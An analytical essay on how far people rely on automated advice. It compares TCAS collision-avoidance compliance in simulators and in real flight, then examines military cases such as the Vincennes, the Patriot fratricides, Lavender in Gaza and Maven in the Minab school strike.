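The best evidence on whether pilots obey automated advice equally in simulators and in flight concerns the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger aircraft worldwide must carry. TCAS is a decision-support system because it usually leaves the flying to the pilot.

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains how the system, known as TCAS, works. Once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, direction and altitude, and projects its path forward in a straight line. If another aircraft could collide with the crew's own within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, a voice in the cockpit says "traffic, traffic", which gives the crew time to look for it.

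If the danger persists, TCAS issues a command, called a "resolution advisory", 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. TCAS measures direction too roughly to recommend a turn, so it only tells pilots to climb, descend or change how fast they are doing so. The software calculates whether climbing or descending would leave more room between the aircraft, then picks the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough vertical distance. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems exchange data so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The pilot should switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand.

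These calculations assume that the pilot will begin to respond within five seconds and then accelerate the aircraft up or down, at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, until it reaches the commanded vertical speed. For a command to climb or descend, that speed is normally 1,500 feet per minute.

### Obedient pilots in the simulator

Before airlines adopted TCAS, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested whether pilots could meet this assumption. In *Pilots' Use of a Traffic Alert and Collision-Avoidance System* (Chappell, Billings and colleagues, 1989), 16 airline crews each flew eight short flights in a Boeing 727 simulator during a working day of about ten hours. Twelve of the crews had TCAS. The crews spoke to air traffic controllers, followed their airlines' normal procedures and had no observer in the cockpit.

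On average, pilots moved the controls 1.9 seconds after a TCAS command. They took longer than five seconds only once in 57 commands, and every manoeuvre was in the right direction. If anything, they responded too strongly, with peak climb or descent rates averaging more than 1,200 feet per minute above what the command required. When TCAS only warned them against changing altitude, they changed it in nine of 19 cases.

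But seven of the eight crews that had the traffic display manoeuvred at least once based on the display alone, which researchers had told them not to do. Pilots guessed that they had taken 3.2 seconds to respond, and their guesses did not correlate with their real times. Surveys that ask soldiers how they would respond to an AI's warning depend on similar guesses.

Chappell and colleagues warned that pilots may behave differently in a simulator, although most behave almost normally in a realistic one. The crews in their experiment received more than 20 times as many commands as pilots do on ordinary flights. The researchers had also sent them a handbook explaining that the experiment concerned TCAS and did not test their proficiency, and that their names would stay out of the records. So the pilots knew what to expect and had nothing to fear from a wrong decision.

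*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports a later experiment that gave pilots more reason to disobey. Airline pilots flew a simulator in busy traffic arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth, with a controller directing them, and the researchers urged them to use their best judgement. Pilots complied fully in only 68% of the runs, though on average they complied for 96.6% of the time that a TCAS command was in force. A pilot who responded a moment late would not count as complying fully, despite having complied for nearly all of that time.

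### Less obedient pilots in the air

Transponders report TCAS commands to radar stations on the ground, so researchers can compare each command with what the aircraft then did. Kuchar and Drumm describe such monitoring around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006. When the command was to climb, 13% of pilots responded as quickly and strongly as the software assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction. None of the 57 commands in the NASA simulator produced a manoeuvre in the wrong direction, though about 14 would have done so at the Boston rate.

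European monitoring also shows weak responses. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, examined 1,176 commands from more than nine million flight hours. The results depended heavily on how responses were scored. On the first measure, the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed eight seconds after the command in 38% of cases. This measure fails some pilots who respond as the system's designers assumed. A pilot who is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when told to climb will need about 11 seconds to reach the required speed, even if he or she pulls up exactly as assumed after the permitted five-second wait.

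Their second method allows for this, and it raised the figure to 55%. Another 31% of aircraft were moving the right way, but too weakly. The same flights can therefore yield a compliance rate of 38%, 55% or 86%, depending on whether compliance means full obedience, reasonable progress or just movement in the right direction. Pilots did worse on commands to climb or descend than on commands to level off, and full compliance with climb and descend commands never exceeded 33% under either method.

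The largest set of records comes from the United States. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) analysed 80,955 encounters from 2008 to 2016. Under its lenient test, a pilot passed by reaching 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, and 56% did.

| Study | What counted as obeying | Share who obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Chappell and colleagues, simulator | Moving in the commanded direction | 100% |
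| Pritchett and Fleming, simulator | Complying fully for the whole command | 68% |
| Kuchar and Drumm, flights near Boston, climb commands | Responding as fast and as strongly as the software assumed | 13% |
| Londner and Moss, US flights, climb and descend commands | Reaching about a quarter of the commanded rate within 15 seconds | 56% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, European flights, climb and descend commands | Reaching the required rate, or as much of it as possible | 33% at most |

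No two rows use the same test, so the table can't show exactly how much behaviour in the simulators differed from behaviour in flight, but the 1989 experiment clearly overstated how well pilots would obey. Part of the difference is in which direction pilots flew, especially around Boston. In Europe, only about 5% of responses to climb and descend commands were in the wrong direction by the fairer method. At that rate, 57 simulator commands would produce about three wrong responses on average, with only about a 5% chance of none. The difference in how strongly pilots responded is more consistent. Simulator pilots overdid the manoeuvre, whereas about 40% of pilots in Europe underdid it.

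One plausible reason, which none of these studies tested, is that pilots in flight worry about hurting the people in the cabin. A sharp climb in a real airliner can throw passengers and cabin crew against the ceiling. The simulator left out both the risk of a collision, which ought to make pilots obey, and the harm that obeying can do.

### Why pilots decline

Fear probably explains little of the disobedience, because most TCAS commands come when no collision is imminent. Londner and Moss cite an American analysis in which 51% of commands came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Another 12% came while aircraft were approaching parallel runways, where they routinely fly close together. American rules let pilots ignore a command if they are sure they can stay clear of the other aircraft, which they can often see.

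How often pilots obeyed varied enormously with the situation. The rows below overlap.

| Situation | Share of US encounters | Pilots who responded |
|---|---|---|
| All climb and descend commands | 100% | 56% |
| Descend command, no parallel approach | 22% | 69% |
| Climb command, no parallel approach | 46% | 58% |
| Command to reverse the aircraft's climb or descent, no parallel approach | 20% | 47% |
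| Command to reverse, during a parallel approach | 16% | 7% |

A pilot in the last row is usually descending to land, can probably see the neighbouring aircraft, and would have to abandon the landing to obey. These cases make up a sixth of the encounters but about a third of the refusals. Pilots would therefore appear to ignore automation if a study tested only this situation, and would appear much more willing to follow it if the study left these cases out.

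The simulator gave pilots fewer of these reasons to refuse. Its encounters were staged conflicts, and its visual display was too crude to show other aircraft realistically. Pritchett and Fleming's study included a controller and a busy approach, and pilots did not always comply even though they were in no real danger. This suggests that everyday complications can account for much of the gap between simulator and flight. But the study used a different measure of compliance, and its pilots flew two decades after TCAS entered service.

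How often pilots receive commands may also affect how they respond. The twelve TCAS crews in the NASA experiment received nearly five commands each in a day. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) found one command for every 6,567 flight hours in busy European airspace. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years. After that long, a pilot may need a few seconds to take in a command, which would use up most of the time the software allows for a response. Commands may be getting more common in some places, as reports of them in Switzerland have increased since 2022 (Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation, *Resolution advisories*, 2025).

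Fear of blame can also make pilots less likely to obey. In guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA warns that crews may hesitate to follow a command because it would take them off the path a controller had cleared, or because they fear "later FAA scrutiny". The FAA adds that a crew that doesn't respond is effectively taking on responsibility itself. It thus reassures pilots who worry about explaining an altitude change, while giving them a reason to worry about refusing the command.

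Pilots can reject good advice because they misread what they see. In the NASA experiment, a captain saw traffic above and told the first officer not to follow a command to climb. He then realised that the other aircraft was descending through their altitude, took the controls and climbed. A count of refusals doesn't separate pilots who make this mistake from pilots who are right to refuse.

### When the software assumes that people obey

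On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. Kuchar and Drumm recount that a controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russians followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended until they collided. All 71 people aboard died.

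TCAS can reverse a command if the situation gets worse, but it didn't here. Its software projected the Russian aircraft's path as if the crew were climbing as commanded, and the projected separation was sufficient until the last few seconds. Eurocontrol later estimated that similar failures to reverse, with one aircraft flying against its command, happened more than 50 times a year in European airspace. Researchers working for Eurocontrol proposed that the software compare the command with the aircraft's actual movement.

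The simulator had correctly shown that pilots could respond properly, which supported the assumption that they would. But the designers needed to know what would happen when pilots did not. An army takes a similar risk if it uses checking rates from an exercise to decide how many reviewers it needs, because it has no margin if they check less in a war.

An average from real operations can mislead as well. Londner and Moss simulated almost four million dangerous encounters, and the estimated risk of a near-collision rose when they replaced pilots' average rate of obedience with rates fitted to each situation. In their model, pilots were less likely to respond when responding would have done more good. The model was built from an enormous record of real flights, but most of the encounters in it were harmless. Pilots about to collide may not behave like pilots who can see that they are safe,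 so applying the model to mortal danger still requires extrapolation.

Some newer versions of TCAS fly the manoeuvre themselves, which avoids the problem of pilots responding slowly. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* describes a simulator study of when pilots switch this feature off. In an experiment by Pritchett and Fleming, automatic flying made full compliance more common. But when the command was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude, it greatly reduced the share of time for which pilots complied. Pilots were evidently still unwilling to accept a manoeuvre that seemed to lead towards the threat, even when they did not have to fly it themselves.

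### An engine fire that was not there

TCAS monitoring shows how often pilots follow advice, but rarely whether they would catch dangerously wrong advice. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias* (1998), with 25 airline pilots who each flew a simulator alone. During one flight, a message falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine instruments showed nothing wrong.

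All 21 pilots who received the fire message shut down the engine. They had said in a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough by itself to make them do so. Afterwards, about two-thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire, although there had been none.

In the model of checking and detection, the product *cd* was zero in this group, but the result does not show whether the pilots failed to look or looked and missed the conflict. Asking them would not settle it, because many recalled evidence that did not exist. This is a strong reason to use software that logs what people look at, as Manzey's group did in its experiments, and a reason to be wary of interviews with officers after a strike.

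Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but those who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, requiring people to justify their decisions did reduce errors. Experienced pilots may already feel professionally responsible in the simulator, so an experimenter's demand adds little. It's also possible that naturally careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable.

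The experiment doesn't show whether pilots would do the same in a real aircraft. Shutting down one engine is a serious step, but an airliner can fly without it, whereas an engine fire may kill everyone aboard. Pilots therefore have good reason to act on a warning that is probably true. Real danger would strengthen that reason, but it would also strengthen the reason to spend two seconds looking at the temperature gauge. With only 21 pilots in the experiment, the true rate of catching the error could have been as high as 13% even in the simulator.

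These pilots followed a false engine-fire warning every time, while pilots in flight disregard many TCAS commands. The simulator explains part of the difference, but the evidence the pilots had probably mattered too. A pilot who gets a TCAS command can look out of the window and see that the other aircraft will miss, but a pilot who gets a fire warning can't see the engine, and normal gauges may mean only that the fire hasn't affected them yet.

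### The F-16 that pulls itself up

Since 2014, military pilots flying the American F-16 fighter have used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. This can save a pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn. Auto-GCAS is not a decision-support system, because it acts by itself, although the pilot can override it. Pilots rely on it by leaving it switched on and letting it finish the manoeuvre.

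Nhut Ho, Joseph Lyons and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots about the system as it entered service. In their first-year results (2017), pilots generally trusted it, and reports that it had saved lives increased their trust. They kept what the researchers call a healthy scepticism, and tended to blame faults on the hardware. The researchers were surprised that activations did not damage the system's reputation, and that a display symbol showing an approaching activation might change how pilots flew.

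The pilots interviewed could really have hit the ground, a danger no simulator can reproduce. But the interviews measured trust rather than reliance, and no group answered the same questions about a simulated version. The interviews show that real danger doesn't have to make military personnel wary of automation. Fighter pilots can trust a system with their lives when it seldom interferes and has saved colleagues.

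That kind of evidence spreads easily through a squadron, because a pilot the system has saved can tell everyone about it. Staff in a headquarters have no comparable witness to tell them whether a targeting recommendation was good or bad.

### From the cockpit to the targeting staff

Pilots should obey TCAS commands even when they doubt them, because ignoring a necessary command may kill everyone aboard, while following an unnecessary one usually means a few hundred feet of altitude change and a brief exchange with the controller. If the first mistake were a thousand times worse than the second, a pilot with no other information should obey any command with more than about a 0.1% chance of being necessary. TCAS commands are often unnecessary but rarely harmful to follow, yet pilots disregard many of them.

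Pilots' disobedience seems to depend largely on what else they know. They can see the other aircraft, hear the controller and feel what their own aircraft is doing. An officer working from a list of targets is closer to the position of the pilots with the false engine fire, but even those pilots had gauges to look at. Officers therefore won't necessarily be warier than pilots, even though following a wrong recommendation to strike kills other people.

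An air-defence crew is more like an airline crew, because it may die if it ignores a correct warning. But if it acts on a wrong one, it may shoot down a friendly aircraft, whereas a pilot would only climb unnecessarily. A crew under daily attack may also hear more warnings in a week than an airline pilot hears in a career, so evidence from TCAS can't show how such frequent warnings affect reliance.

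Aviation's method of measurement applies to war better than its numbers do. Transponders reported each command and radar recorded each response over thousands of flights, so researchers could learn that pilots obeyed less often in flight than in the simulator, without anyone planting an error. Armies could have their software record every recommendation, which evidence the officer opened, how long the officer took and what happened next. Comparing a unit's logs from war with its logs from exercises would show whether officers accept and check recommendations at different rates in war. The rate at which they detect errors would be harder to compare, because armies often have no record of who was at the target as good as radar's record of where both aircraft were.

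## What wars have shown about reliance on automated advice

Armed forces have followed, ignored and misread automated advice in combat since at least the 1980s. Outsiders know most about the cases in which people were killed by mistake, because governments and journalists investigate those. These cases show how people go wrong when the stakes are real, but not how often they handled such advice well.

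### The airliner that seemed to dive

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the data to the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner took off from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used and flew towards the ship. Crew members identified it as an F-14 fighter. In the half-minute before the captain decided to fire, one of them reported that the plane was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing.

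The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) opens with a review by Admiral William Crowe, then the country's most senior officer. Crowe wrote that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. If so, the crew's error was the reverse of automation bias, because they believed something that the system's data contradicted. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role in the incident.

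But the crew's equipment made the mistakes easier to make. The F-14 identification seems to have begun with an electronic reply in a code that Iranian F-14s were using. The airliner was not sending that code. An operator had aimed the query at the airfield and had to move it by hand to follow the aircraft, so the reply may have come from a different plane. The large display also did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Crowe recommended looking into adding this.

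According to a text quoted in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, a mix-up of track numbers was also to blame. On this account, the captain asked about the aircraft using a number that the computers had reassigned to an American jet far away over the Gulf of Oman. That jet was in fact descending, and the crew accurately reported its data. Crowe wrote that investigators never satisfactorily explained the altitude reports. Reuben Pitts, who led the team that analysed the Aegis data, thinks much of what people have written about the incident is wrong, according to the notice for a talk he gave at Johns Hopkins APL (2009).

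Crowe argued that correcting these mistakes would probably not have saved the airliner. He reasoned that the captain had less than five minutes, the aircraft did not answer radio warnings, and the crew would have assumed it was hostile even without the F-14 label. Crowe was defending officers under his command, and he blamed Iran for starting the fight. In 1992, Newsweek and ABC News reported that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters.

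David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, wrote in the naval magazine *Proceedings* in 1989 that he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat. His ship was not in the gunfight. This suggests that danger and workload contributed to the Vincennes crew's error, although the ships also had different captains, crews and equipment.

### The Patriot crews who trusted their screens

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of Patriot air-defence missiles made the opposite mistake. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both men aboard, after the software classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile heading straight for the battery. On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the software classified it as a ballistic missile.

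British investigators reported in 2004 that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The crew checked the classification by sending an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. In the model of checking and detection, the crew's query was a check with little chance of detecting this error. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

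John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, spent years studying how crews used Patriot. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) and earlier analyses, he argued that the Army had automated the system without working out what its operators would still need to do, and had then given them too little training to supervise the software. He also described a culture that taught operators to react quickly and trust the system without question. Testers had seen Patriot misclassify aircraft long before the war. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, agreed in 2005 that operators had learned to trust the software. It also blamed unreliable electronic identification and poor communication between units.

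In the second shootdown, trust in the software may have mattered less than how the battery was set up. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the incident. After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby. When the system detected an apparent ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired without an order to fire. An experiment in which participants must accept or reject each recommendation could not reproduce this error.

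Hawley's account supports the view that results from exercises carry over to war, because the crews did in combat what their training had taught them. A peacetime test that planted false missiles might well have predicted the problem, but it would have needed a realistic mix of traffic. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. If the software mistook one flight in 5,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would have produced about eight false missiles, almost as many as the real ones.

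The Patriot crews and the Vincennes crew all fired at harmless aircraft because they believed the aircraft were attacking them, although the Patriot crews had followed a machine's error and the Vincennes crew had missed correct data. Perhaps danger makes people more willing to believe any sign of an attack, whether or not it comes from a machine. If so, a frightened crew would follow false alarms more often than a calm one, but would also be more likely to disregard correct evidence that an aircraft is harmless. Researchers who measured only a single rate of reliance would miss both changes.

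### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The Israeli officers who chose targets in Gaza from 2023 were mostly in no danger from the people they were assessing. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published testimony from six intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine*. They described Lavender, a system that rated how likely Palestinians were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers mainly checked that the target was a man, and one said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and dealt with dozens a day.

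According to Abraham's sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90% were correct, and then approved Lavender for wide use. If that accuracy held for all 37,000 people the system marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. An officer who confirmed that every target was male would still have caught very few of those errors.

An officer who approves 60 names a day at 20 seconds each needs only 20 minutes, so volume alone does not explain the speed. The officers presumably had other work, and they described constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets. They also said the army had asked them to treat Lavender's output much like an order, without examining the reasons for it. By their account, commanders had chosen this reliance as a policy, whatever the officers thought of the machine.

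The Israeli military denied this. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, said it did not use AI to identify militants, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

In December 2024, the Washington Post reported that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to corroborate a machine's prediction, but reduced this to one when the war began. It also reported that some poorly trained soldiers attacked without any. Even one piece of independent evidence is a better check than confirming that the target is a man, so the officer who spent 20 seconds per name may not have been typical. The Post's account also conflicts with the military's claim that analysts always examined targets independently.

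These accounts are hard to reconcile with *Black Box Warfare*, in which Israeli personnel preferred intelligence from people to intelligence from a machine. Time pressure may explain part of the difference, since participants in the experiment had no superior demanding more targets quickly. Orders had also changed. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike on even a low-ranking militant. An officer who might have rejected a doubtful strike under the old limits could have approved it under the new ones without trusting the software any more.

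The two groups may also have differed. Abraham's sources had worked in targeting and were willing to speak to a journalist, perhaps because what they had seen troubled them. Few participants in the experiment are likely to have approved targets in Gaza. Finally, an officer who prefers human intelligence may still approve a name in 20 seconds when he has only the machine's list.

### Minab and the stale database

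On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began their war against Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. Maven identified which friendly unit was best placed to attack each target, and proposed routes and weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

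A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that is the pace of the strikes, not the time anyone had to assess each target. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each one. But fixed sites may have been on a list for years.

One of the sites was a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, while Iranian officials said more than 175 people died. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two American officials who said a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the strike was based on outdated targeting data.

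The first detailed account of AI's role, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), placed little of the blame on the software. Its sources, former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said that the American military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have checked the compound again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They could have used software to compare old and new satellite images, but nobody outside the military knows whether they did.

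The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on why the list was wrong. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. American doctrine includes an optional process, target vetting, for testing whether the intelligence is accurate, but it remains unclear whether anyone used it for Minab.

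In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They agreed that the database was out of date, but gave reliance on AI a larger role. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to these people, Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day and some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) adds that some staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. Erfan's headline goes further than this evidence, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything.

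These accounts are partly compatible. Bad data can explain why the recommendation was wrong, and reliance on Maven can explain why nobody caught the error. But they disagree about whether Maven had much to do with a fixed target of this kind. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff made both kinds of automation error, by accepting a wrong recommendation and by taking the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound. Most reliance experiments would have missed the second error.

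The age of the pictures may not explain everything either. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But Erfan describes a satellite image from 2018 that already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, even the old imagery could have shown a school. Reviewers would then have either failed to look or missed it, and the published accounts don't show which.

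They also do not show how much time reviewers had. Suppose 20 people, an invented number, split 1,000 targets and each worked 12 hours a day for two days. They would have had about 29 minutes per target, ample time for an internet search that would have turned up the school. Two reviewers would have had about three minutes per target.

People on all sides have reasons to shift the blame. Staff who approved the target may prefer to say that the software misled them. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. Critics of Maven sometimes cite its accuracy. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts it at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, based on Pentagon data published in 2024. Those figures come from tests of recognising objects such as tanks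 in images, so they have little bearing on a building mislabelled in a database.

The US had also cut other safeguards before the war. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended a programme to reduce civilian harm in 2025, widened the categories of permitted targets and let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, and no such specialist reviewed the Minab site. A larger team might have caught the error even if everyone else had relied on Maven just as much.

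### An unpublished inquiry and a changed system

The Pentagon's findings could settle some of these questions, but according to O'Connor they were still unpublished on 26 November. In May, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported that an American commander considered the inquiry nearly finished. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described pressure from Congress to release the findings. Bloomberg reported in October that officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

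Even the full report may not show who checked what. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* mentions interviews with service members who took part in the strike. They may misremember what they checked, as the pilots with the false engine fire did.

Central Command changed its procedures before publication. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official databases. Analysts also use more public information and must do more to update the information on old targets before a strike.

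These changes should catch some errors like the one at Minab. They may also encourage staff to rely on Maven to find errors, as some reportedly did before it could. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that staff used to catch half of the outdated entries on their own. If Maven now flags 80% and staff stop looking for the rest, 20% get through instead of 50%. But if an enemy or a gap in the data cuts the 80% to 30%, then 70% get through. An exercise could test whether staff still look for errors themselves by including outdated entries that Maven does not flag.

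### Barisha and Somalia

Maven was used in combat long before the Iran war. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026; also published by The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*), describes a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home.

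The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If the men were civilians, Maven still correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was in deciding that the vehicle was a threat. Maven may have contributed to that error by drawing attention to the vehicle at a tense moment, but a test that scored only the accuracy of its detections would count this one as a success.

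Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the American military introduced Maven in December 2017. He reports that civilian harm rose afterwards, and finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made strikes more accurate. This is a fair reason to question claims that AI protects civilians, but much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase.

Other things changed at about the same time. President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, and US Africa Command's own count of strikes rose from 35 that year to 63 in 2019. The command also began to acknowledge some civilian deaths in 2019, after pressure from Amnesty International, so changes in reporting can affect the totals. The number of strikes that used Maven is secret.

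Suppose that the number of strikes doubles from 40 to 80 while civilian deaths rise from 20 to 30, so that deaths increase by half but deaths per strike fall by a quarter. Critics of Maven could cite the first change and supporters the second, but neither would show Maven's effect, because looser rules could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths in each. It would be better to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes from the same months that did not. Even that comparison would measure harm rather than how much officers relied on Maven, since they might have checked its output carefully and then applied permissive rules.

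### Why there is no wartime rate of reliance

To calculate how often people follow wrong advice, a researcher needs the number of wrong recommendations, including those that people rejected. Nobody has published that number for any of these wars. These three invented armies each carry out ten wrong strikes:

| Invented army | Recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Share of wrong ones caught | Wrong strikes |
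|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor system, careful staff | 10,000 | 500 | 98% | 10 |
| Good system, average staff | 10,000 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Better system, staff who approve everything | 10,000 | 10 | 0% | 10 |

A journalist who uncovered all ten strikes could not tell the armies apart. In practice, a journalist would find only some of the strikes, and would be more likely to find one on a school than one on an empty warehouse.

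People could easily mistake figures from the Iran war for the rate at which staff accepted Maven's suggestions. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and O'Connor reports that the allies struck more than 1,000. These similar totals don't show that staff accepted every suggestion, because the allies could have rejected some and struck other targets that Maven never suggested.

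Patriot's error rate depends just as much on which total is used. Crews are known to have shot at 11 targets in 2003, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of those targets were mistakes. Measured against the coalition's 41,000 flights, the rate is one mistake per 20,500 flights. Neither figure includes the times the software raised a false alarm and the crew held fire, which probably happened often. Robert Riggs, a reporter who travelled with a Patriot unit, told CBS in 2004 that false targets kept appearing and that operators wondered whether they were real.

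Successful overrides seldom become public. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, but this became public only in the 1990s. Carlson's judgement about the Iranian airliner is known only because another ship shot the plane down. When an officer removes a school from a target list, there is no strike to investigate.

It is also impossible to separate the effects of stakes, haste and orders, because they changed together.

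| Case | Danger to those deciding | Time to decide | Orders and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Gunboats fighting the ship | Less than five minutes | Revised rules told captains not to wait until someone shot at them |
| Patriot and the Tornado | A missile apparently homing in on the battery | About a minute | Training taught crews to fire early and trust the system |
| Gaza | Usually little | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Commanders accepted more civilian deaths per strike |
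| Minab | Usually little | Unknown | Lower-ranking officers could authorise lethal force |

The Patriot crew might have done the same thing if they had been just as rushed but in no danger. The officers in Gaza might also have acted the same way under the old limits on civilian deaths. Neither possibility can be tested, because no army fought the same battle twice with only one condition changed.

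Armies could learn more from their own wars without planting false advice. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards whether the answer was right. A unit could pick accepted and rejected recommendations at random and investigate them as thoroughly as it would a scandal. If it found no errors in 300 accepted recommendations, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 of all the recommendations it accepted were wrong. The rejected ones would show how many errors the staff had caught and how many real targets they had wrongly rejected.
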